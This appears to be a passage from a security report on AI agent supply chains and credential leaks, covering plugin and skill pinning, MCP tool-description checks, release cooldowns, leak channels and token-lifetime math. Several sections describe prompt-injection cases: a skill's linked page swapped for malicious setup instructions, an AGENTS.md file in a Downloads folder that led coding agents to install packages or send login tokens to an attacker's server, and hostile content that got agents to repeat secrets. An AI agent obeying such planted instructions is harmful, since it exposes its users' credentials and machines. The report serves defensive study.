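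The retailer should update its agents, but it can also rely less on this check by copying each approved plugin into a repository it controls and having its agents install from there. An outside publisher then can't alter what the agents receive. Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins refer to.

### Content behind a link

AIR had shown three months earlier that an attacker can change what a skill does without changing its files. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test skill called "brand-landingpage", which offered to build web pages with Google's Stitch design tool. AIR submitted it to a skill marketplace on GitHub that had around 36,000 stars. The marketplace accepted it after a few days, which made the skill look as popular as the marketplace itself. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

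The skill told the agent to install a "Stitch SDK" by following instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first, the site led to Google's real documentation. The scanners that AIR tested, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, found a clean package with a plausible link and marked it safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

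AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes that figure to AIR. The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed it independently and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method doesn't depend on the number, because the scanners judged the files they received and the harmful instructions were on a page that AIR wrote later.

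Pinning the skill to the exact commit that passed the scan would have made no difference. The retailer could instead copy the linked instructions into the skill's folder, review them there and pin the whole folder. The copied instructions must not tell the agent to install the newest version of another program, because that program could also change after the review. If a skill needs live pages, the retailer can limit which addresses the agent may contact and require approval before the agent runs anything it downloads.

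These restrictions rule out some useful skills, such as one that summarises the news, which needs live pages. The important distinction is whether the agent treats a page as material to summarise or as instructions to follow.

### Pinning a remote server's tool descriptions

The retailer can't pin the payment server's code, but it can pin the text that the server adds to the model's context. The security company Trail of Bits released a tool for this, mcp-context-protector, introduced in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). It is a wrapper that sits between the host and an MCP server and checks the messages they exchange.

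When the retailer first connects the payment server, the wrapper blocks all its features and doesn't forward its tool descriptions to the model. An employee opens a separate program, reads the server's general instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their inputs, and approves them. The wrapper saves the approved text in a local database. This is called trust on first use, because the first approved version becomes the standard for all later comparisons.

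According to the documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the wrapper compares the text at the start of each connection and again whenever the server announces that its tools have changed. It ignores differences that don't matter, such as the order of the tools. Suppose the payment company changes one description:

```diff
- "description": "Refund an order in full or in part."
+ "description": "Refund an order and email the customer a receipt."
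```

The wrapper would hide `issue_refund` from the model until an employee approved the new text. The new text is probably harmless, but the employee would learn from it that the tool also sends emails, which the original review didn't consider. If the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the entire server.

The wrapper identifies a local server by the command that starts it. If the command names version 2.1 of the ticket server, changing the version to 2.2 makes the wrapper treat it as a new server and require approval again. If the command doesn't name a version, the package can change without the command changing, and the wrapper will detect this only if the instructions, descriptions or inputs change too.

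Pinning tool descriptions would probably have missed the postmark-mcp backdoor. The malicious line was in the code that sent the email, and Snyk found no other notable change, so the tool's description and inputs presumably stayed the same. The operator of a remote server could make a similar change without the user receiving any new files. Pinning descriptions defends against new hostile text in them, and it needs to be combined with limits on what each server can access.

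The choice of fields to compare also matters. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 found that pinning only what an approval dialog showed caught one of eight test cases. The test doesn't measure how often real attackers use the omitted fields. The wrapper also can't compare tool results with an approved copy, because they are supposed to differ from one call to the next, but it can send them to a separate scanner and quarantine suspicious ones.

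A company with a large software interface may revise its tool descriptions every time the interface changes. Trail of Bits warns that users who receive too many approval requests may miss malicious changes or stop using the tool, so it recommends that security engineers review frequent changes centrally. At the retailer, one person could then approve each new description once for all support agents.

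Trail of Bits also describes a proposed extension to MCP, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, which uses signatures to show that a server's configuration is authentic and unchanged. It would require the makers of both servers and agent applications to change their software and manage keys. The wrapper is easier to adopt because it needs no cooperation from them, but the employee has to judge the first version without a signature.

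The NSA recommends running MCP servers locally where possible, especially for private data. The retailer could replace the payment company's remote MCP server with a local one that sends requests to the same payment service. It could then inspect and pin the server's code, although the payment company would still control how its service responds. The retailer would also have to maintain the server and install its security patches.

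### Pinning and security patches

A pinned component doesn't receive fixes until someone changes the pin. For example, the flaw in mcp-remote let a malicious server run commands on a user's machine. A company that had pinned the flawed version would have stayed exposed after the maintainers released a fix, and by then attackers could have read about the flaw.

Pinned versions need to be actively managed, but this doesn't require going back to automatic updates. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of MCP agents and tools with their versions, patch history and known security problems, and choosing projects that are still actively maintained. When a publisher announces a flaw in the ticket server, the owner can check whether the retailer uses the affected version, review what changed in the new one, and move the pin to it.

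Security fixes need a faster route than other updates. Suppose the ticket server has 24 releases a year, four of which fix security flaws, and the retailer waits seven days before installing each release. The retailer would run software with a known flaw for 28 days a year. Reviewing and installing the four fixes within one day would reduce that to at most four days, and the other 20 releases could still wait seven days.

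An attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent fix to get it onto the faster route. The retailer should look for confirmation outside the release, such as a security notice on the publisher's website or an entry in a vulnerability database, and still read what has changed. But real fixes don't always come with a notice. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 didn't mention Plugin4Shell, so a customer who relied on them would have had no reason to install the update urgently.

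### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period, or cooldown, means refusing to install a release until it has been public for a set time. It gives the publisher, security companies and other users a chance to find malicious code first. The wait has to come before installation, because some packages run code as soon as a user installs them.

On 22 April 2026, an attacker published a malicious version (2026.4.0) of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line program on npm. Bitwarden confirmed that the package was available for 93 minutes, from 5:57 pm to 7:30 pm Eastern Time. It found no evidence that the attacker had accessed users' password vaults, and said that anyone who had not downloaded the program from npm during that time was unaffected.

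The package may have been available for slightly longer. Robert, a technical blogger, cites the security company SafeDep's finding that the malicious version appeared at 21:22:59 UTC, or 5:22:59 pm Eastern Time. If that time and Bitwarden's end time are both correct, users could download it for about 127 minutes. Either way, waiting a day, or even three hours, before installing new versions would have protected everyone who did so.

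A user on Bitwarden's forum said the package was downloaded 334 times, but Bitwarden did not confirm that figure in its statement. Robert reports that the package ran its malicious code through a script that starts during installation, so inspecting it after installation would have been too late to stop the code from running.

Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. Robert blames a compromised build tool from the security company Checkmarx in Bitwarden's GitHub repository. According to a comment attributed to a Bitwarden employee and quoted on Bitwarden's forum, the cause was a malicious Checkmarx extension on an engineer's computer. Another forum user inferred from the project's build files that releases went through npm's Trusted Publishing, which accepts packages only from an approved build process. If the attacker used that process, the malicious package could have carried a provenance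 record that correctly listed Bitwarden's repository as its source.

Other cases are less favourable to waiting:

| Case | How long the harmful version was available | One-day wait | Seven-day wait | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwarden's command-line program | 93 to 127 minutes | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Up to about eight days | Fails | Uncertain | Protects |
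| AIR's test skill | No new release | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The result of a seven-day wait for postmark-mcp depends on when the package disappeared. Version 1.0.16 would have passed the wait on 24 September, and Snyk found that the package was gone by 25 September. OSV, a public vulnerability database, published its entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September. A retailer that checked the database as soon as the week ended would have found no warning.

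Waiting works partly because other people install the release first, and users sometimes notice strange behaviour that scanners miss. If everyone waited a week, some malicious code might go unnoticed for a week longer. The Bitwarden case suggests that some would still be caught early, because security companies can examine new packages without being victims. Bitwarden says its own security team identified the package, and iTnews' *Checkmarx-style supply chain attack hits password manager Bitwarden* reports that researchers at Socket and JFrog identified it too.

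Attackers can also write code that stays inactive until a typical waiting period has passed, so the retailer still has to compare each new version with the approved one when the wait ends. It could wait 14 days for ordinary releases, allow confirmed security fixes after a same-day review, and keep running the pinned version in the meantime.

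## How agents' credentials leak

A retailer can approve the right version of its ticket server, pin it, and still lose the help-desk key. Many leaks begin with a mistake by an honest person, such as a developer who leaves a key in a file or writes a program that prints it. An attacker only has to find the key later. The retailer's key could escape from any of these places:

| Place | How the key gets there | Who may be able to read it |
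|---|---|---|
| Source code | A developer writes it into a script | Anyone with a copy of the script |
| Configuration file | An employee pastes it in during setup | Programs under the same user account, and anyone who receives the file |
| Environment variable | The host passes it to the server at startup | The server, and usually any program it starts |
| Log or printed output | A program prints it to help with debugging | Anyone who can open the log, and often the model |
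| Model's context | The agent reads a file, message or output that contains it | The model's provider, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it |
| Saved conversation | The host stores a record of the session | Anyone with access to the stored records |
| Web request | The client attaches it | Whoever runs the server at that address |

### Source code and configuration files

Programmers were leaking keys through source code long before agents existed. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding hardcoded secrets (keys or passwords written directly into a file), counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

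Coding agents contributed to the rise. Commits that named Claude Code as a co-author had a leak rate of 3.2% over the year, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The gap had closed by December, when Claude Code's rate was 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for human programmers. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the yearly rate of 3.2% is higher than the highest monthly rate GitGuardian reports, 31 per 1,000 in August. At its peak, Claude Code's rate was at least double the usual one by either measure.

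Agents have also added a new kind of file that often contains keys. The host needs to know how to start each MCP server and which credentials to give it, so the retailer's configuration might include an entry like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "helpdesk": {
      "command": "helpdesk-mcp",
      "env": { "HELPDESK_API_KEY": "the-actual-key" }
    }
  }
}
```

If an employee uploads this file to share the setup with colleagues, the upload includes the key. GitGuardian found that the setup guides for popular MCP servers often show keys in this position or in the command that starts the server. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes the same practice in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

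GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and verified that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it detected them. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets and PostgreSQL connection strings 14%, according to the web page for GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*. GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of credential, so some of the other 21,891 secrets may also have worked.

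The MCP total is less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million secrets that GitGuardian found that year. However, it covers only public files, and developers are less careful with private ones. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones.

Some keys are stored on another company's computers. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, customers who connect Microsoft Copilot to an outside security product give Microsoft their credentials for that product, which Microsoft stores on its servers. A single flaw in such a service can expose many customers. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a registry that also hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token that gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to thousands of customers' keys.

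### How MCP servers authenticate

The most widely cited figures on MCP credentials come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of 5,205 GitHub repositories by the security company Astrix. A language model read each project's README, the file that explains what the project does and how to install it, then judged whether the project was a real MCP server and what kind of credential it used.

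| Credential | Share of all servers | Share of servers that need a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key or personal access token | 53% | 60% |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 10% |
| Unknown type | 26.4% | 30% |
| Any credential | 88% | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares. A personal access token lets a program act with the permissions of the user who created it, and often works for months or years.

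About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages seem to describe about 3,600 servers, not 5,205. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a new way to authenticate agents, still repeats the larger number. Skverer also warns that the model probably made mistakes about which servers needed credentials.

Even if every server in the large unknown group used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, still well below the 53% for static credentials. But README files don't show how often users replace their keys, so Skverer is assuming that these credentials are "rarely rotated". The survey also covers only open-source projects, mostly popular ones, as they were in October 2025. Commercial remote servers may well use OAuth more often, since MCP bases authorization for remote servers on it.

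### Environment variables

Skverer found that 79% of the API keys reached their servers through environment variables. MCP's rules for local servers call for this method, and it keeps keys out of the source code. But the values often come from a configuration file like the retailer's.

A program also normally passes its environment to any program it starts. If the payment token is in the host's environment, the ticket server may receive a copy it doesn't need. An agent that can run commands can read these values too. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which a specially written title on a proposed code change led several coding agents to leak secrets. The agents were running in automated build systems, with the secrets in their environment.

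Keys also tend to spread across a machine. GitGuardian examined data that the Shai-Hulud 2 worm had collected from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as editor settings, build output and tool caches. Deleting a key from one configuration file would often leave several copies behind. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build systems, so the average may be different for employees' laptops.

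### The study of 17,022 skills

Programmers often print values while testing a program and sometimes forget to remove the print statements. In ordinary software, a printed key may end up in a log that few people open. But when an agent runs a script, the host usually adds whatever the script prints to the model's context. Chen and colleagues found that this was the most common way skills exposed credentials.

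The researchers drew a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills from all 170,226 active and historical skills on the SkillsMP marketplace on 12 February 2026. They counted a credential as leaked if it reached any recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed for its stated purpose. Under this definition, a weather skill may send its key to the weather service, but printing the key counts as a leak.

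| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Collected the code and instructions | 17,022 |
| Keyword search | Looked for key formats and words such as "token" | 8,679 |
| Static filters | Looked for credentials that the code sent, logged or saved, and for suspicious instructions | 3,156 |
| Sandbox | Ran each skill with fake credentials | 1,427 |
| Manual review | Compared each skill's behaviour with its stated purpose | 520 |

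Claude Code used each skill in an isolated container. Every fake credential contained a unique marker, so the researchers could recognise it in network traffic, files or printed output. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the outside content it read. They manually reviewed a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

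Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 remaining skills. They judged 907 to be benign, because those skills openly sent a credential where it needed to go. The other 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues between them. In 83 of these skills the researchers found deliberate malice. The remaining 437 were merely careless, and their 1,371 issues fell into four groups:

| Careless practice | Issues | Skills affected |
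|---|---|---|
| Exposing credentials in logs, printed output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoding credentials | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure storage, such as in command-line arguments | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary or leftover files | 5 | 5 |

The 1,007 issues in the top row make up 73.5% of the careless issues, which is the paper's figure for debug logging. They make up 59% of all 1,708 issues.

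One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token after the user signed in. This put both tokens in the model's context, where a hostile instruction on a web page could lead the agent to repeat them. Chen and colleagues confirmed this attack in the sandbox. The leak is especially serious because a refresh token can be used to get new access tokens after the old ones expire.

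About 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials showed signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI coding tools are making hardcoded credentials more common. But they don't report how many of the other skills had AI assistance, so the figure can't show that AI-assisted skills leak more often.

#### What "exploitable" means

Chen and colleagues classify 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable because a credential leaked through at least one channel while the skill was running. The other 54 had hardcoded keys that never appeared during a run. These skills are not safer, because anyone who reads their source code can copy the keys.

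The paper says that the 466 skills leaked "during normal execution", but its sandbox results are less clear. Only 283 of the 520 skills (54%) leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one, and the researchers needed hostile content to trigger the leak. The tests used fake credentials, so they show that leaks were possible, not that anyone had stolen a real key.

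#### Copies that survive removal

After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks, which are copies of a project that other people control. Deleting a key from the original does not remove it from the forks.

The paper calls these surviving credentials active but does not describe testing whether they still worked. Many leaked keys do seem to keep working. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% were still valid. Owners often never notice the leak, or they delete the key from a file without cancelling it.

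#### How far the results extend

The sample is large enough that chance would shift the 3.1% rate by only about a third of a percentage point. If the rate holds across the whole marketplace, about 5,200 skills are affected. The researchers did not weight skills by how often people install them, so the rate does not show how many users are affected. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

The study probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in any depth and could lose track of a key copied from one variable to another. However, its definition of a leak is broad and includes a key that reached the model's context even if no outsider saw it. The results are therefore good evidence that about 3% of skills on SkillsMP expose credentials unnecessarily, but they don't show that attackers have obtained keys from 3% of skills.

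### The model's context and saved conversations

A key can reach the model's context without any faulty skill if the agent reads a message that contains one. Employees paste keys into tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence while fixing urgent problems. Of the internal incidents from 2025 that GitGuardian analysed, 28% involved only these tools and another 4% involved both these tools and source code, so a company that scans only its code would miss most of the keys in its messages.

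Once a key is in the context, the host may send it to the model's provider with every later request in the same conversation. The agent might also copy it into a customer reply or a code comment. Chen and colleagues recommend that hosts remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model receives it. This works best for keys with a distinctive format, but about 45% of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 had no format tied to a particular service. A plain password can look like any other word.

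Hosts often save conversations so that users can return to them, so the key remains stored after the task that needed it is finished. In the Cursor incident, a few records of past sessions contained credentials that gave the attacker access to other services. Agents may also save notes and working files. OpenClaw agents keep their files in folders called workspaces, and GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users had made public. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. The retailer can limit this risk by deleting old sessions and protecting the ones it keeps as carefully as its keys.

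### Requests sent to the wrong address

A token can leak even if it never appears in a file, log or conversation that an attacker can read. The client attaches the token to every request, so anyone who can change where those requests are sent can receive it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the client sets up the encrypted connection with the attacker's server.

Researchers at the security company Forever Security demonstrated this in October 2026, after investigating a different attack. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an instruction file the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use such files to explain how to build and test a project, so coding agents look for them when they start in a folder. This one was aimed at OpenAI's Codex and contained an instruction to install a malicious package. Forever Security says its software stopped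 the installation before any code ran, and that nobody knows how the file got into the folder.

The researchers then wrote their own file to test Anthropic's Claude Code. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that the file presented a small settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. Some companies do send their AI requests through their own gateway, so the change could look legitimate. It actually redirected Claude Code's requests from Anthropic to a server the researchers controlled, and each request carried the user's login token.

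Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. Markovic notes that it normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones. The researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex, which followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. A login token was stolen only in the researchers' test, not on the customer's computer.

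An attacker would also need to get the file onto the victim's machine. A website can save one to the Downloads folder without a click, although *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that browsers differ. In a test by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file automatically and showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The user then has to start an agent in that folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers run agents there, but David could not check this figure. The same report also makes a different claim, that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents at all.

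Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow instruction files. That reasonably describes how agents read the files, but it is less convincing for the change of address, because an agent's software could refuse to send a login token to a new address until the user confirms that address outside the conversation. Ganesan's proposal would go further by tying each key to one service, making it useless at any other address.

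Component approval and pinning would not have caught the planted file, because nobody installed it. David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run. If an agent has already sent its token to the wrong server, correcting the address prevents further leaks but does not cancel the stolen token.

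## How credential lifetime limits the exposure window

A stolen token works until it expires or the retailer revokes it, so a short lifetime helps most when revocation is slow. The lifetime also has to be short compared with the time the thief needs, since a token that expires after an hour does little to stop a thief who empties the account in a minute.

### Average exposure

Suppose the retailer replaces a key every T days, a thief copies it at a random moment, and the retailer revokes it D days after the theft. D includes the time to notice the theft and the time to act on it.

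With T = 90 and D = 10, there is a one in nine chance (10/90) that the next scheduled rotation comes within ten days of the theft. If it does, the thief has the key for five days on average. Otherwise the thief has it for the full ten days. Mean exposure is therefore (1/9 × 5) + (8/9 × 10), or about 9.4 days. The same reasoning gives a general formula:

- If D is shorter than T, mean exposure = D − D²/(2T).
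- If D is equal to T or longer, mean exposure = T/2.

In the second case, rotation always comes first, so the speed of revocation makes no difference.

| Key replaced every | Revoked after 1 hour | Revoked after 1 day | Revoked after 10 days | Never revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 minutes | 23.9 hours | 9.4 days | 45 days |
| 7 days | 60 minutes | 22.3 hours | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
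| 1 day | 59 minutes | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Quarterly rotation adds little when the retailer detects thefts quickly. If it would revoke a stolen key after ten days, rotating every 90 days shortens the exposure by about 13 hours on average, or 5.6%. If it would revoke the key after one day, the average reduction is about 0.6%.

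Rotation helps more when thefts go unnoticed. Suppose the retailer revokes 80% of stolen keys within a day and never notices that the other 20% were stolen. With quarterly rotation, mean exposure is 9.8 days, and the unnoticed thefts account for nine of those days. Weekly rotation reduces the mean to 1.4 days. An organisation that looks only at how quickly it handles known thefts will underestimate how much rotation reduces exposure.

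Published cases suggest that D can range from days to months. *The Price of Inference* reports that GPT-4 keys left in non-production files on GitHub lasted 48 hours on average. Quarterly rotation would shorten such short exposures by about half an hour on average. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public repository for almost six months. Quarterly rotation would have limited each credential's exposure to 90 days, provided the contractor did not upload the replacements too.

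Keys on public websites can last even longer. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. Older copies of the same pages showed that these keys had been public for 12 months on average. This average leaves out keys that their owners had already replaced. For example, only 283 of the 1,515 possible AWS (Amazon Web Services) keys still worked. Owners removed about half of the exposed keys within two weeks of hearing from the researchers, so many keys probably stayed public mainly because their owners didn't know about the leak.

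Mean exposure is a useful measure when the damage grows with time. *LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) cites an estimate that a thief running AI models on a stolen account can cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. At that rate, a 9.4-day exposure would cost about $434,000 and a 7.5-minute exposure about $240.

### The chance of harm before expiry

Some damage takes only one action. A thief who has downloaded the retailer's customer list no longer needs the key, so expiry prevents the damage only if it comes before the download.

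Suppose harm comes at a constant rate λ after the theft, which makes the average wait 1/λ. If a stolen token has r minutes left, the chance of harm in that time is 1 − e^(−λr). A theft at a random moment leaves anything from zero to T minutes, with every value equally likely. Averaging over those values gives:

Chance of harm before expiry = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

If the average wait is five minutes, λ is 0.2 per minute. The chance of harm is then about 9% for a one-minute token, 68% for a 15-minute token (where λT is 3) and 92% for a one-hour token, assuming nobody revokes the token first.

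Replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token therefore greatly reduces exposure but still leaves a thief this fast with a two-in-three chance of success. The chance falls in proportion to the lifetime only once the lifetime is much shorter than the thief's usual delay. The assumption of a constant rate makes little difference except for very short lifetimes. If every thief took exactly five minutes, the chance would be 92% for a one-hour token, 67% for a 15-minute token and zero for a one-minute token.

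GitGuardian suggests credential lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for agents that work directly with a user, and 15 to 60 minutes for agents that work in the background. With a five-minute average wait, the chance of harm is 37–68% in the first range and 68–92% in the second.

The chance is higher if the thief copies each token as soon as the service issues it, because the token's full lifetime remains. The formula is then 1 − e^(−λT), which gives 95% for a 15-minute token and 18% for a one-minute token. The Google Workspace skill that printed its tokens straight after sign-in would have leaked them this early.

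### How quickly thieves use stolen keys

To measure how quickly thieves use leaked keys, researchers plant decoy keys and record when someone first uses them. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes an experiment of this kind from 2020. More recent experiments have looked at several kinds of leak.

Researchers at Entro, a company that sells monitoring for machine credentials, posted working AWS keys with limited permissions on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which Codatus took 75 private GitHub repositories, each containing an AWS key, and made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Codatus has an interest in the result because it is developing a product that warns customers when a private repository becomes public.

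Two other experiments measured time from when a thief read the key. In *Compromised in 90 seconds*, CyberDesserts (2026) placed decoy keys in settings files on a server that resembled AI infrastructure. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy machines that gave thieves temporary AWS credentials. One automated scanner also looked for the settings files of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools.

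| Experiment | Date | Clock starts when | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparitech | 2020 | The key appears on GitHub | 1 minute |
| Entro, reported by Cabra | 2025 | The key appears on a public site | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| CyberDesserts | May 2026 | A thief reads the key | 30–105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Codatus | June 2026 | The repository becomes public | 6 minutes at the fastest, about 8 for most first visits |
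| hrbrmstr | August–September 2026 | The decoy issues the credential to a thief | 10 seconds, on two separate days |

In the last column, the times for keys on GitHub include the time someone took to find them, while the thieves in the CyberDesserts and hrbrmstr experiments already had the keys. The times therefore don't show that thieves became faster between 2020 and 2026. All five experiments used AWS keys, which have a recognisable format and are easy to test, so a thief who finds the retailer's help-desk key in a log may need much longer to work out what it opens.

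The first use of an exposed key doesn't always cause harm. In the Codatus experiment, 134 of the 139 uses by outsiders only checked that a key worked. The other five came from one machine that listed databases and servers in the account. Some of the outsiders may not have been criminals. The SANS Internet Storm Center posted its own decoy keys and found that almost all the tests of the keys it posted on GitHub came from a single company. Keys it posted elsewhere sometimes went untested for days.

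In a November 2025 attack observed by the security company Sysdig, an attacker went from leaked credentials to full administrator access in eight minutes, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* adds that the attacker compromised 19 AWS identities and apparently used AI-generated code. If every attacker needed exactly eight minutes, one who stole a one-hour token at a random moment in its lifetime would have an 87% chance of gaining administrator access before it expired. The chance would be 47% for a 15-minute token and zero for a five-minute token.

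The table below applies the formula for random thefts to a range of average delays. The five-minute row repeats the earlier example, and the others use round figures from the experiments.

| Average delay before use | 1-hour token | 15-minute token | 5-minute token | 1-minute token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| 90 seconds | 97% | 90% | 71% | 27% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 68% | 37% | 9% |
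| 17 minutes | 72% | 34% | 13% | 3% |

Even a one-minute token will usually still be valid when a thief uses it within ten seconds. Revocation is unlikely to stop the thief sooner. CyberDesserts notes that AWS's activity log typically delivers events 5 to 15 minutes after they happen, so anyone who relies on that log will learn about the first use too late to prevent it. The remaining defence is to limit what the credential can do. The thieves in hrbrmstr's experiment tried to run an AI model within ten seconds, but the credentials had no permission to run one.

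Short lifetimes are more reliable against repeated use. In the CyberDesserts experiment, someone was still using a stolen key at least 17 hours after the researchers shut down the server. Some machines that used the keys had never contacted that server, so the original thieves had presumably passed the keys on. In the Codatus experiment, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again. A one-hour token would have stopped most such later uses even if nobody had noticed the leak.

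### When expiry does not end the access

The formulas assume that the thief gets one copy of one credential and can't get another. An attacker with continuing access to the machine or process can steal each replacement as it arrives.

If a foothold lasts F days and nobody revokes the last stolen token, mean exposure is about F + T/2. Suppose a hostile ticket server stays on the retailer's machine for 30 days:

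| Credential lifetime | Mean exposure with a 30-day foothold |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 75 days |
| 1 day | 30.5 days |
| 15 minutes | 30 days and 7.5 minutes |

A short credential lifetime ends the attacker's access soon after someone removes the server, but it does not limit access during the first 30 days. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) says that when a compromised MCP server steals short-lived tokens, the attacker's window lasts no longer than one task, but this is true only if the server is removed before the next task. The retailer's agent would load the same server for every ticket and give it a new credential each time.

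A stolen refresh token has a similar effect, even if the thief has lost access to the machine. Suppose the payment service issues one-hour access tokens and a refresh token that works for 30 days, and the retailer revokes stolen credentials after ten days. A thief with only the access token can use it for 30 minutes on average. A thief with the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens for about 8.3 days on average, because T is now 30 days. An organisation that advertises one-hour tokens should also know how long a thief could keep renewing them.

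*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would bar an agent from passing on a permission that lasts longer than its own. It would also require work that needs long-term access to renew a short-lived permission repeatedly, with a record of each renewal. These records give the retailer more chances to notice a thief, though they don't stop the thief from renewing.

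The attacker may also use the stolen credential to create a new one. If the retailer's 15-minute token can add users to the payment account, the attacker may need only a few seconds to create an account that works indefinitely. The exposure then depends on when the retailer finds the new account. Agents that only issue refunds do not need permission to create users or keys, and removing that permission protects the retailer better than shortening the token's lifetime.

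### Rotation against an attacker who keeps coming back

An attacker who loses access may steal the key again, and the retailer may never learn that either theft happened. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender who compete for control of one resource, such as a key. The defender takes control by replacing the key, and the attacker by stealing it. Each move has a cost, and neither player sees the other's moves when they happen. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves.

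Suppose the retailer replaces its key every week and the attacker steals it every four weeks, with each schedule starting at a random time. The chance of a theft in any given week is one in four. A theft comes halfway through the week on average, so the attacker has a working key for half a week before the retailer replaces it. The attacker therefore has a working key for 1/4 × 1/2, or one eighth, of the time. The half week is the T/2 from the exposure formula, applied to repeated thefts.

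#### Why regular rotation works

In the paper's main result for this kind of play, players learn nothing about each other's timing during the game. Van Dijk and colleagues compare strategies that choose the time between moves at random from a fixed distribution with periodic strategies, which always leave the same interval. They prove that, for a given average rate of moves, a periodic strategy with a random starting time beats all the others.

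If a retailer rotates a credential every seven days, a thief can use a stolen one for 3.5 days on average. If the retailer instead alternates between gaps of two and 12 days, it makes just as many replacements, but six out of seven thefts fall in the longer gap, so mean exposure rises to about 5.3 days.

The game also shows why it helps to make rotation easy. Suppose the effort of replacing the key is worth 0.1 days of control to the retailer, and the effort of stealing it is worth two days of control to the attacker. At equilibrium, the retailer rotates the key every four days and the attacker steals it every 80 days, and neither can do better by changing only their own rate. The attacker controls the key 2.5% of the time, which just offsets the effort of stealing it. If the retailer rotates any faster, the attacker does better by not attacking at all.

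#### Attackers who can see the schedule

Rotating keys at fixed intervals works badly if an attacker can learn exactly when the last rotation happened. The attacker can then predict the next rotation, steal the new key immediately afterwards and keep control almost all the time. A thief can detect a rotation by trying the stolen key. Random intervals make the next rotation harder to predict.

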